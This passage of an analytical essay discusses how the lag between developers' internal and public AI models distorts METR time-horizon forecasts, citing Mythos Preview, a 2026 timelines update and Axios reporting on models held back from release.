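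If past models came out two months after completion but the developer kept a new one internal for a year, the public would get it ten months after the forecast date, even though research had gone exactly as predicted. If the developer never released the model, the forecast would seem to fail even though the company was using the capability every day.

The choice of starting model has a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at its release in February 2026. At one doubling every 110 days, a public model would reach one month of work (167 hours) around the end of March 2027. Mythos Preview was available only to Anthropic and its partners. If the forecast starts from that model on April 7, with the 40.3 hours predicted from its AECI score, the same growth rate gives them a one-month model in mid-November 2026, more than four months before the public. Both dates are rough,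 since the growth rate comes from a newer suite of tasks and the 40.3 hours is itself a prediction.

The date when models reach a given time horizon can depend more on the kind of task than on who has access to the models. For software tasks whose results are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years as of March 1, 2026. METR likewise found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks. On such tasks, publicly available models may have had a one-month horizon two years before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

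Trends in release dates are least suited to predicting events inside developers. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* extended the pace of early 2026 to forecast horizons of about six months in early 2028, which would probably let AI companies double the speed of their internal research. METR's assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the old rate in October 2026, and that AI was probably the main cause. Much of the forecast's error may come from its assumption that a doubling would require six-month horizons, rather than from the dates. But the forecast also started from public models, while the speed-up depended on the models Anthropic's staff were using.

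In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company will internally have AI that can replace its best human researchers. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. METR's assessment was their largest single reason for the change. The forecast could come true months before any release, and outsiders might be unable to confirm it at the time.

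The lag may now be growing. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

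If the lag before release grew from two months to eight over the next year of development, twelve months of progress would be spread over eighteen months of public releases, and the measured slope would be two-thirds of the true one. Research could speed up by half during that year without changing the public trend. A government that relied on the chart would see steady progress and conclude that it had as much time as before.

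METR argues for assessing each company periodically, rather than each model at public deployment, because of the risk from models that companies already use internally. Periodic assessments would also give forecasters a date and a score for models that a release chart leaves out, if the assessor were allowed to publish both.
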